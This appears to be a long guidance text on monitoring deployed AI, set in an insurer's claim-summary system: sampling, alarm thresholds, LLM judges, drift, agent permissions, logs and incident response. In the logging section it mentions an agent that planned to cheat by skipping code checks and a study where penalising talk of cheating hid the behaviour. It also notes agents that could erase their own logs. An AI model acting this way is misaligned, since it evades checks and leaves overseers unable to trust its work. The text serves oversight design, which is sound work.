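Staff can start using a general tool for high-stakes work without anyone changing its risk ranking. The insurer approves an assistant for meeting minutes and ranks it as low risk. In the spring, a claims handler finds that it writes good letters, and by summer half the team uses it to explain to customers why their claims have failed. The insurer still lists it only as "meeting assistant, low risk". Similarly, clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs wrote patient notes with tools that their department thought of as search engines.

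A system given the wrong rank is also held to the wrong limits. In CDDO's model, a service must pause if its accuracy falls below 70% in R1 or 92% in R3. A tool that has come to be used for eligibility decisions but is still classed as R1 could be wrong in a quarter of cases without triggering a pause.

To prevent this, the insurer should list and rank each use separately, so that "meeting minutes" and "refusal letters" are two entries even if one product does both. It should redo the ranking whenever a tool is given a new task, a new group of users, a new kind of data or a new ability to take actions. Staff won't always report these changes, so the owner should also ask a few users every six months what they did with the tool that week.

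The owner of a system may have the authority to stop it but not the means. The head of claims may be entitled to stop the summaries, but only the IT department can open the administrator's console that contains the setting, and IT puts the request in a five-day queue. Or the claims software may copy the date of loss from the summary into the payment calculation, so that switching off the summaries also stops payments. The insurer can find both problems by switching the system off for an hour on a quiet morning and timing how long the shutdown takes. It should then have IT approve future shutdowns in advance, so that a phone call is enough.

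### The insurer's assignment of duties

The insurer can put all of this on one page. The heading lists the permitted use (helping handlers find facts in a claim file), the prohibited uses (deciding claims and writing refusal letters), the rank (high) and the date of the next review.

| Duty | Who, with deputy | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Own the system | Head of claims; claims operations manager | Approves new uses, keeps the list up to date, decides when staff may use the summaries again |
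| Run the weekly check | Claims quality manager; a senior handler | Draws 200 summaries each Monday, has an experienced handler compare them with the files, reports nine or more faulty ones the same day |
| Review the check | Risk officer; compliance manager | Rereads 20 of the sampled files each quarter, examines every alarm, reports to the risk committee |
| Halt the system | Claims quality manager; duty manager out of hours | Orders a halt without asking permission, then tells the head of claims |
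| Switch it off | IT service desk; on-call engineer | Removes access within 30 minutes, confirms by phone, rehearses twice a year |
| Deal with the supplier | Contracts manager; IT manager | Receives notices of changes, reports faults, chases replies |
| Run the manual fallback | Claims team leaders; senior handlers | Put urgent claims first and report the backlog daily |

A smaller firm can give several of these duties to one person, but the system's owner should not also be its reviewer. In a four-person business, the manager might own the system, a colleague might review it, and anyone might be allowed to stop it.

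While the summaries are off, handlers decide each claim from the original file, so the insurer must keep that file complete and treat it as the authoritative record. The WA Government's *Reference Architecture* (2026), a proposed design for public agencies in Western Australia, recommends the same for AI-assisted services. Each handler should also decide a few claims a month without a summary for practice, since someone who joined after the summaries were introduced may never have worked through a full file alone.

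The fallback will be slow. Suppose a claim takes twenty minutes with a summary and thirty without. The same staff would get through about 6,700 claims a week instead of 10,000, leaving 3,300 waiting. Team leaders would prioritise customers who cannot live in their homes over those with lost luggage. After a false alarm, six reviewers could check a fresh sample of 200 within a day, by which time about 670 claims would be delayed. If the supplier needed three weeks to repair a real fault, the backlog would reach about 10,000 claims, so the head of claims should decide in advance how large a backlog justifies hiring temporary staff.

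## Detecting problems early

The names on the insurer's page are useful only once somebody notices a fault. Each Monday the claims quality manager has 10,000 new summaries and time to have 200 of them checked. The manager's instructions are to raise the alarm if the checks find nine errors. An organisation writing its own instructions has to decide what counts as an error, what error rate is normal, how many outputs to check and how many errors should raise the alarm. It also has to decide how much of the checking it can leave to software, to another language model or to the people who complain.

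### Choosing what to measure

The easiest starting point is the harm the organisation wants to prevent. The insurer therefore counts material errors and ignores clumsy sentences. It should count omissions separately from false statements, because checking whether each sentence is true won't reveal what was left out. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a Californian health system checked notes drafted by an AI scribe for four types of error. Omissions were the most common, appearing in 18% of notes, while 11.5% contained something the AI had invented.

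Reviewers also need a written definition with examples. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of language models to grade the importance of details in clinical notes. Without written criteria, two models agreed little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, another pair reached 0.66. The models and details differed between the two tests, so the criteria may not explain the whole improvement. But a clinician from outside the study who used the same criteria matched nine of twelve grades exactly and was one grade away on the other three. The insurer could write down a dozen borderline cases, such as a date of loss that is wrong by one day, which matters only if the policy began or ended around then.

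Some measures take less work and are worth collecting for every summary. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, suggests checking accuracy for different groups of patients monthly, the rate at which staff reject the system's advice weekly or monthly, and final outcomes quarterly or yearly. The rejection rate is easy to misread. If handlers correct fewer summaries than they did in the spring, the summaries may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped checking them. In the Californian pilot, one doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%, a difference that probably has as much to do with the doctors as with the scribe. Such figures are not error rates, but a change in one is a good reason to read more files.

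### Setting a baseline

The same pilot is a reasonable model for a first baseline. Over two months, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes, and Taylor and colleagues asked each doctor to rate 20 of their own. The doctors rated 356 notes, and 19 of those (5.3%) contained an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. But the doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than they had agreed to. If they skipped the form on their busiest days, the sample includes too few of the notes they had least time to check.

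Even with a perfectly random sample of 356 and 19 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 3% to 8%. Similarly, if the insurer's launch review covered 200 summaries and found four errors, the true rate could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 5%. With 1,000 summaries and 20 errors, the range narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%. Reading 1,000 summaries takes about 167 hours, which the insurer can spread over the first five Mondays if nothing changes in the meantime.

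If the baseline error rate is wrong, the alarm will go off too often or too rarely. Suppose the alarm is set at nine or more errors a week. If the real rate was 3% all along, it will go off in about 15% of weeks, or eight times a year, and staff will keep searching for a change that never happened. If the real rate was 1%, it could double and the alarm would still go off in only one week in fifty.

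A supplier's performance figure is no substitute for testing a model on the organisation's own data. *Evaluation and Monitoring* gives the example of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its supplier reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well it separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Hundreds of health systems had installed the model by the time researchers at one hospital system tested it on their own patients and measured a score of 0.63.

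The reviewers' answers can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes, written by clinicians and published for testing AI systems, against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Before the insurer relies on its reviewers' answers, it should have two handlers read the same fifty files separately and see how often they disagree.

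### How many outputs to read

If an insurer's model writes 10,000 summaries a week and mixes up customers who share a surname in one summary in a thousand, the fault affects about ten customers a week. If the insurer reads 100 summaries, it has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, because the chance that none of them contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 3,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. That would take 500 hours at ten minutes a file. At 200 files a week, it would take fifteen weeks, and the fault would have reached about 150 customers by then.

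Dividing three by the rate of a fault gives a quick estimate of how many outputs to check to be likely to see it. The same rule works backwards. If a manager checks 200 summaries and finds no mix-ups, the true rate of mix-ups could still be as high as three in 200, or 1.5%.

Random samples are good for tracking common errors but often miss rare ones. To find those, the insurer can check more claims of the kinds where it expects trouble. For example, the Monday sample includes only about two claims in languages other than English, so the manager could draw another twenty from that group. Errors in these extra claims need a separate count, because if the group has more errors, adding them to the main 200 would push the total towards nine and set off false alarms.

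Software should draw the sample, since a handler who picks files by hand will tend to avoid the 300-page ones.

### Setting the threshold

The number of errors in a sample varies by chance even if the system has not changed. For rare events, the Poisson distribution describes this variation well. If a sample contains *m* errors on average, the chance of finding exactly *k* is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, and the chance of an alarm is the sum of these probabilities for nine or more errors. At the insurer's 2% baseline, four errors are expected and the chance of an alarm is about 2% a week. At a 4% error rate, eight are expected and the chance is about 41%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.41, or about 2.5 weeks.

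The same formula shows what the insurer would gain or lose with other choices. The last three columns assume that the error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%.

| Read each week | Alert at | False alarms a year | Weeks with an alarm | Average weeks to alarm | Extra faulty summaries by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 errors | 0.9 | 21% | 4.7 | 930 |
| 200 | 8 errors | 2.7 | 55% | 1.8 | 370 |
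| 200 | 9 errors | 1.1 | 41% | 2.5 | 490 |
| 200 | 10 errors | 0.4 | 28% | 3.5 | 710 |
| 400 | 15 errors | 0.9 | 63% | 1.6 | 320 |

Choosing between the rows requires a judgement about harm to customers as well as statistics. Moving the threshold from nine to eight would avoid about 125 faulty summaries each time the rate doubled. If one in ten of those led to a £400 underpayment, customers would be spared about £5,000 in underpayments. But the change would also cause one or two more false alarms a year, each delaying about 670 claims. An insurer might reasonably keep nine if its customers are waiting for money to repair their roofs.

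Smaller rises are harder to catch. If the error rate goes from 2% to 3%, the weekly alarm takes about six and a half weeks on average to go off. The insurer can add a second alarm that goes off when the 800 summaries from a four-week period contain 23 or more errors. This happens in about 6% of four-week periods at the 2% baseline and about 60% at 3%. A few kinds of error, such as including another customer's medical history in a summary, should set off an alarm the first time they occur.

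### How often to check

The specialists at the NIST workshops did not agree on how often organisations should monitor their AI systems. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, and one attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The question is easier to answer if the organisation first decides how much harm it could accept before discovering a fault.

Time to detection has three parts: the wait for the next check, the wait for the count to cross the threshold, and the wait for somebody to read the result. Reading more files shortens the second part but does nothing for the other two. To shorten the first, the insurer could read forty summaries a day instead of 200 on Monday, and sound the alarm when the latest 200 contain nine errors. This takes the same number of hours and could bring an alarm forward from Monday to the previous Wednesday. (It also gives chance more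 opportunities to produce a nine, so the insurer may need to raise the threshold to ten.)

Some checks should be prompted by specific events instead of a schedule. After a supplier's update or a storm, or when two customers make the same complaint, the manager can have an extra 100 files checked the next day. A small organisation that produces twenty AI-drafted letters a month can check them all.

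*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a trade-off among false alarms, detection delay, the number of cases experts must label, and the size of the patient groups being examined. An organisation with a fixed budget for labelling can improve one of the other three only by making another worse.

### What human reviewers miss

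The calculations so far assume that reviewers notice every error in the outputs they check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had written them by hand and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

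An experienced claims handler knows the rules far better than someone who has just read a short tutorial, so the insurer can hope for more than 31%. Some of the other results are more likely to carry over. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference. When people had to type in the right value for each figure they marked as wrong, they marked fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. At the insurer, a second person can quickly clear a false flag, but nobody will look again at an error the reviewer let through. The form should therefore let the reviewer tick "wrong" without entering the right value.

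Reviewers may also be more confident than they should be. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault, so they missed defects that produced no visible failure and still felt confident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the wider tendency to rely too much on automated output, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

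Human review is still useful. *For the record*, a review of research on voice tools in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the order of work matters. If the insurer's reviewer reads the claim file and writes down the date, cause and amount of the loss before opening the summary, they can check the summary against their notes and see whether any of these details are missing.

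If reviewers consistently catch 80% of errors, a measured error rate of 2% means a real rate of 2.5%, and a rise will still show. A decline in their attention is more dangerous because it can hide a rise. If the real rate doubled to 5% while tired reviewers caught only 40% of errors, the measured rate would stay at 2%. The insurer can test for this by slipping ten summaries with known errors into each month's reading, leaving them out of the official count, and recording how many the reviewers find.

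### Automated checks and the flood of alerts

Software can check all 10,000 summaries for faults that a simple rule can describe, such as a date of loss later than the date of the claim, a policy number that doesn't exist, or a name that doesn't match the policyholder's. The name check could find the surname mix-up on the day it began. Software is much worse at finding faults that nobody has written a rule for.

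*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest. Of the incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms in generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

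Inexperience may explain part of the difference. Nearly 46% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other services. In one example, a monitor sends an alert when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. Such a monitor cannot detect wrong answers, which users often report, according to Chen and colleagues.

These figures come from a supplier and end in early 2024, so a deployer cannot use them to estimate how much its own monitors would miss today. They also exclude every fault that nobody noticed, so the monitors' true share was lower than the remaining 61.7%. Still, engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors had detected them, partly because the alerts often included a link to instructions for fixing the problem.

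A check that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a check catches 90% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and is used to look for the fault that affects one summary in a thousand. Among 10,000 summaries a week, ten are faulty, and the check flags nine of them along with about 500 of the 9,990 sound ones. Under 2% of the alerts are real, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes 85 hours a week, more than twice as long as the Monday sample. After a month, even a conscientious employee would be dismissing alerts without opening the file.

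The same check's alerts are much more likely to be real when the errors are common. If it looks for material errors of every kind, at the 2% baseline, it flags 180 faulty summaries and 490 sound ones, so about 27% of the alerts are real. For rare faults, reducing false flags is the most effective improvement. If the check flagged only 0.5% of sound summaries, it would produce about 59 alerts a week instead of 509, and nine would still be real.

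Sidhu and colleagues warn that sorting alerts may become more work as the number of systems and monitors grows. Before switching on another check, an organisation should therefore work out how many alerts its named reviewers can properly investigate in a week. It should also drop or tighten any check that has produced only false alarms for several months.

### Asking another language model to check

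A second model can read every summary alongside its claim file, which is beyond any rule and would be too much work for a team of people. How well this works depends on the type of error. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted fault, and had eight designs of AI judge score them. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

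Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers made little difference. It helped to break up the task, so that the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this found 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 1% of the insurer's summaries left out something important and the first version did equally well there, it would catch about 25 of the 100 each week, and roughly one alert in twelve would be real. That is useful, but three-quarters of the omissions would still get through. (Fox works for the company Composo, though the results are hardly an advertisement for AI judges.)

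The checking model should come from a different developer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, while a reviewer from another model family made 2.3. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a nine-judge panel, drawn from seven model families, that was worth about two independent votes.

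A judge's raw count is not an error rate either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that correcting it requires a set of cases labelled by people, which shows how often the judge catches a real error and how often it flags a sound output. The correction is then simple:

> true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If a judge catches 90% of faulty summaries, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and flags 6.7% overall, the estimated true error rate is (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2%. If an update then raises the judge's false-flag rate to 6% without anyone noticing, it will flag about 7.7%, and the old correction will give an error rate of 3.2%. The insurer would seem to have a serious problem with its summaries, even though only the judge has changed.

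Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one correction for two models can make the worse one look better. The insurer therefore needs newly labelled cases whenever the judge or the summarising model changes. Its handlers already provide these by labelling 200 cases every Monday. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a separate correction for each measure and each field of work, and continued human checks on safety, where the judges differed most from people.

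People should also keep reading some of the summaries that the judge passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 25. Even when the AI flagged all such errors, the figures were 21 and 27, because there were some types of error it could not detect. This is only a simulation, but the same reasoning applies to the insurer. Its random sample is the only check that doesn't depend on someone having guessed what might go wrong.

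### Reports from staff and customers

Reports can reveal a fault sooner than sampling when the fault is rare but obvious to the person it affects. The surname mix-up reaches ten customers a week. If one case in twenty leads a handler or customer to complain, the insurer will hear about it after two weeks on average. The Monday sample would take five or six weeks to include its first example.

Problem reports are no use for measuring how common a fault is. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop attendee who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and cite research suggesting that people may not report problems if it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. An underpaid customer who has never seen the summary won't know there is a fault to report. A month without reports may mean that the system is working, or that the reporting form takes too long to fill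 in.

The insurer could put a "this summary is wrong" button next to each summary and attach the file automatically, so that handlers can report a fault with one click. It should also tell customers that AI helped to process the claim and how to challenge the result. *Statement 38* recommends several channels for feedback and suggests that agencies consider an anonymous one, which would suit an employee whose manager chose the system. Someone also has to answer the reports, because handlers who hear nothing back are unlikely to keep reporting faults.

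### Drift when the right answer comes late

For some systems, no reviewer can establish the right answer in time. An employer may not know for a year whether a recommended candidate was a good choice. Organisations usually look instead for drift in the inputs, which software can measure at once. But a change in inputs, such as the insurer's flood claims after a storm, need not reduce accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) start from this point in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*.

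Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. If the insurer changes its policy so that cover depends on whether a window was locked, the claim files will look the same, but leaving the lock out of a summary, which was harmless before the change, will now be a material error. *Evaluation and Monitoring* calls this concept drift, as opposed to covariate drift, where the inputs change. It adds a third kind, in which a technical change upstream alters the data, as when a new scanner cuts off the last page of every letter. Simple checks for missing pages and empty fields, of the kind Helsedirektoratet recommends for health data, can catch this quickly.

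The population stability index is a common measure of how much inputs have changed. The insurer could sort last year's claims by size into ten bands, each with a tenth of the claims, then find what share of this week's claims falls into each band. For each band, it would subtract the old share from the new one and multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of the ten results. Zero means the shares haven't changed, and many companies treat 0.2 as an alarm.

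That alarm is useless when there are few cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard set of income records in which nothing had changed. The index raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300 or more. Fifty records split across ten bands leave about five in each, and chance can easily turn five into two or nine. A clinic with 50 patients a day should therefore combine a week's data before it calculates the index.

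Singh prefers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions and, in a simulation, raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30. That rate may be unrealistically low, because the test's setting allows a false alarm one time in twenty, which would normally produce about 1.5 in 30 days even for a single measure. The simulation also used only one set of tabular data, so an organisation should test any detector on a few months of its own uneventful records before relying on it.

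Nguyen and colleagues instead look for disagreement among predictive models, and report few false alarms when a shift in the data did no harm. The insurer could adapt this by having a second model extract the date and amount of each loss, then tracking how often the two models differ. A sudden rise in disagreement would suggest that the files have become harder to read, but this check would miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

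The right response to an input alarm is to read more files. If the share of flood claims triples, the manager can draw 100 of them the next morning and count the errors. Halting the system just because the weather has changed would harm customers needlessly. When slower evidence arrives, such as the results of appeals, the insurer should check whether its early signals had moved in the same direction, and stop collecting those that hadn't.

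### Watching what an agent does

Organisations need to check what an AI agent does as well as what it writes. If an insurer's agent reports "claim settled, customer paid", the report may be accurate even though the agent paid the customer twice. To catch the error, the insurer has to compare the report with the bank record.

Errors are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent takes 20 steps to settle a claim and each has a one in 200 chance of going wrong, about one task in ten will contain a wrong step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an agent can keep a wrong fact and reuse it later, and how one mistake can lead to several others. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of tasks from the first step to the last. The paper also points out that restoring a system may not undo the consequences outside it. Correcting a payment record, for example, does not recover money that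 has already left the account.

Weekly checks are too slow for irreversible actions. An agent that pays 2,000 small claims a week could repeat the same mistake 2,000 times before the next check. Actions are easier to check by rule than prose is. Before each payment, software can confirm that the amount is below a limit, that the account belongs to the customer and that the claim is still unpaid. It can also stop all payments if the hourly total exceeds, say, twice the highest normal figure.

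Organisations should monitor an agent's permissions separately, because an agent that gains access to a new system can do new kinds of damage even if it makes no more mistakes than before. Sidhu and colleagues include changes in an agent's permissions and tasks among the information an organisation should preserve. The insurer can also compare the agent's actual permissions with the approved list every day and raise an alert for even one discrepancy. It should also check daily for attempts to open systems the agent has no reason to use, and raise an alert for even one attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

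There is much less evidence on agents than on summaries and notes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Rao and colleagues report that identifiers for tracing what a particular agent did are not yet standard. An organisation that gives an agent more freedom than those systems had will find few tested thresholds to copy, so it has good reason to start with low payment limits and raise them slowly.

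### What guidance could settle and what it could not

A regulator or trade association could make part of each decision once for all organisations, but the rest depends on facts that only the organisation using the system has.

| Choice | What guidance would have to specify | What the organisation has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A definition of a material error for one type of work, with borderline examples | Which errors would change its own decisions |
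| Baseline | The fewest outputs to review, and how to state the margin of error | The measured rate, and whether it is acceptable |
| Sample | Random selection, and the rarest fault that each sample size is likely to reveal | The hours it can afford, and which groups need extra checks |
| Threshold | False alarms and average delay for a range of thresholds | How much delay it would accept to avoid a false alarm |
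| Frequency | The longest acceptable time to detection for each level of harm | The timetable, and which events call for an extra check |
| Human review | A test with planted errors, and the share reviewers must find | Who reviews, and how many files each person can read carefully |
| Automated or AI review | A test on cases labelled by people, repeated after every change | The catch rate, the false-flag rate and the number of alerts staff can handle |
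| Reports | The least information a report needs, and a deadline for replying | The channels that its staff and customers will actually use |
| Drift | Which inputs to track, and how many extra outputs to read after an alarm | Normal seasonal variation |
| Agents | Which actions need a check beforehand, and an alert for every unapproved change in permissions | Payment limits, approved permissions and normal levels of activity |

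## Keeping records and documenting incidents

When the insurer finds nine faulty summaries on a Monday, it knows that it probably has a problem. To find out when the problem began, which customers it has affected, and whether the supplier changed something, the insurer needs records that it started keeping weeks earlier.

### What to log before anything goes wrong

*AI System Observability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the financial industry, lists what a financial institution should record, including users' inputs, the model's outputs, every call between the AI system and other software, successful and failed logins, and the versions of the models, data sets and software libraries in use at the time. An organisation can turn this list into a manageable log by asking which questions it would have to answer after a mistake.

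| Record | What it contains | What the insurer can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, any standing instructions the insurer added, a list of the documents sent | Whether the right facts reached the model |
| Outputs | The full summary, as the handler saw it | What the mistake was |
| Version and settings | Model version, temperature, the service used, the time | When the system changed |
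| An agent's actions | Each use of a tool, the tool's reply, any human approval | What the agent did, whatever its own report claims |
| An agent's permissions | The systems and payment limits open to it that day | Whether it stayed within its limits |
| Human overrides | Corrections, rejected summaries, the final decision | Whether the mistake reached a customer |
| Safeguards | Changes to filters, thresholds and instructions, with the approver's name | Whether the insurer had weakened a check itself |

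At 500 words each, a year's summaries take up less than two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The claim files are much larger, but the insurer already keeps those, so the log needs only a list of the documents sent to the model and a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do. If someone later replaces a surveyor's report with a corrected one, the hash will show that the model worked from the old figures.

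Human overrides can easily go unrecorded. A claims handler who spots a wrong date in a summary may type the right one into the payment form. The customer gets the correct amount, but the faulty summary stays in the log, and six months later nobody can tell that there was a near miss. Whenever the date in the form differs from the one in the summary, the claims software could display the question "Was the summary wrong?", which the handler could answer with one click.

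*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it uses. The logs can include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which many agents work through a task before acting. During a test of one OpenAI agent, this text contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks that its code was supposed to pass. A plan like this is a useful clue, but the absence of one proves little. The paper also cites a study in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could remove the evidence without removing the behaviour. Some suppliers don't give customers the chain of thought at all.

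An organisation can test its log before an incident occurs. For example, a risk officer could pick a claim from three months ago and give the IT department an hour to find out which version of the AI system wrote the summary, which documents it used and what the claims handler changed. Any question the department can't answer in that time points to a gap in the log.

### Keeping the log long enough, and intact

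The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems would be too short for many insurance disputes, because a customer may challenge a refusal a year after receiving it. The insurer could keep the full text for eighteen months, and keep a short entry with the version, time, document hashes and decision for as long as it keeps the claim. These periods are examples. FINOS leaves the choice to each institution, which has to balance troubleshooting, legal requirements and the cost of storage. A named person must be able to suspend automatic deletion on the day an incident begins. Otherwise the oldest entries, which may show how the fault started, can be deleted during the investigation.

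Few people need to read the whole log. Engineers can usually work with versions, times and error codes, without customers' names. An investigator can have full access to the claims under investigation until the case closes. The log should also record who opened which records.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable. One way is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who alters an entry also changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the software should also send the latest hash each evening to someone outside the IT department, such as the risk officer. If the risk officer's copy doesn't match the log, someone has rewritten the log.

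An AI agent could also damage the log without trying to hide anything. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. An insurer's agent told to free disk space could delete the record of its own payments. Separate software between the agent and its tools should therefore write the log, and the agent's account should not have permission to edit the log, delete it or change the logging settings. The insurer can also compare the number of payments in the log with the number at the bank every day, and should investigate a missing entry as carefully as a wrong payment.

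### The privacy of customers and staff

A log that lets the insurer trace every mistake also holds many medical reports, addresses and bank details. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that tracing mistakes conflicts with protecting privacy, since collecting less data protects people but makes mistakes harder to trace.

A common compromise is pseudonymisation, in which software replaces each name with a code and keeps the key somewhere else. The insurer couldn't use full anonymisation because it may have to write to a customer whom it underpaid. But codes give less protection than they seem to. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from similarly treated data. A summary of a fire at a small-town bakery on a given night identifies the baker even without a name. The insurer should therefore restrict access to the coded log almost as tightly as to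 the original files, and leave out whatever an investigation would never need, such as passport scans.

Staff also have reason to worry about the log, which shows when each handler opened a claim file and for how long. This would help the insurer tell whether handlers still check the summaries, but also let a manager rank them by speed. If handlers expect this, some will open every file and leave it on the screen while they do something else, and the log will no longer show who is checking. The insurer can avoid this by reporting the figures for whole teams, opening an individual's record only for a specified incident, and putting both rules in writing before it starts collecting the data.

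### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ in how much harm they require. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", and the AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms and near harms. The table applies each definition to two of the insurer's cases: the summary that wrongly described a policy as lapsed, which the handler caught, and a £400 underpayment.

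| Definition | What has to have happened | The policy error the handler caught | The £400 underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A "hazard", because it could plausibly have led to an incident | Arguably an incident, as harm to property |
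| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | An incident | An incident |

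The word "alleged" means that the database can record a case before anyone has proved what happened, but a company deciding whether it has a legal duty to report may have to investigate first.

Laws can require reports of incidents that have not yet hurt anyone. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report when a model deceives them to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

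None of these definitions settles whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. For an internal record, one incident per cause works best, with a list of affected claims attached. If the insurer opened 600 records for 600 wrong dates, its staff would spend their time on forms and might not notice that one update had caused all the errors.

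### Why the internal record should be wider

An insurer that recorded only the incidents it must report by law would have almost no records. Underpayments of £400 would go unrecorded, so if one fault caused 120 of them, the insurer could not work out that they came to £48,000.

Near misses also tend to come before actual harm. If handlers catch nine wrong dates for every one that leads to an underpayment, the insurer has nine chances to find the fault before it costs a customer money. Aviation and healthcare have long collected near-miss reports for this reason, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

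A record of every reported error and near miss can become useless if each entry takes half an hour. The insurer could log each one in a single line, with the date, claim number, version and type of mistake. It would write a full record only if an alarm goes off, a customer suffers a loss, or the same mistake is logged three times in a month. An organisation that already has a system for complaints or safety reports can add the question "was AI involved?", which would have helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

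### The first day of an incident

Suppose the insurer's supplier updates its model before work starts on Monday 7 September, and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The model writes 2,000 summaries each weekday evening. The first two Monday samples after the update contain six and seven faulty summaries, both below the alert threshold of nine. The third, on 28 September, contains eleven.

The insurer triages the errors first. A second handler, who hasn't seen the reviewer's notes, rereads the eleven files, which takes just under two hours. The claims quality manager then asks how much harm each error could do, how many customers it might affect, whether the insurer can reverse it and whether it is still happening. There is no standard scale for ranking AI incidents, so the insurer has to write its own. A short one is enough, as long as it requires staff to stop the system before they investigate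 a top-level incident. Here the summaries are feeding into payments and the fault is continuing, so the manager tells staff to stop the system.

Containment includes switching off the model and stopping work that may rely on its output. The IT service desk blocks that evening's batch and withdraws the summaries that handlers haven't used yet. Team leaders hold back refusal letters that haven't been posted.

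For an agent, staff would also cancel queued payments and withdraw its passwords, since blocking the chat window may leave scheduled tasks running. *AIR: Improving Agent Safety through Incident Response*, or *AIR* (2026), describes software that detects an incident, contains it and restores a safe state, then writes a rule to block the same incident in future. The researchers tested it on a coding agent, an embodied agent of the kind that controls a robot, and an agent that operates a computer. In some cases they could not score the repair because the agent's action was irreversible. The insurer's record should therefore list separately what staff stopped, what they repaired and what they could not undo.

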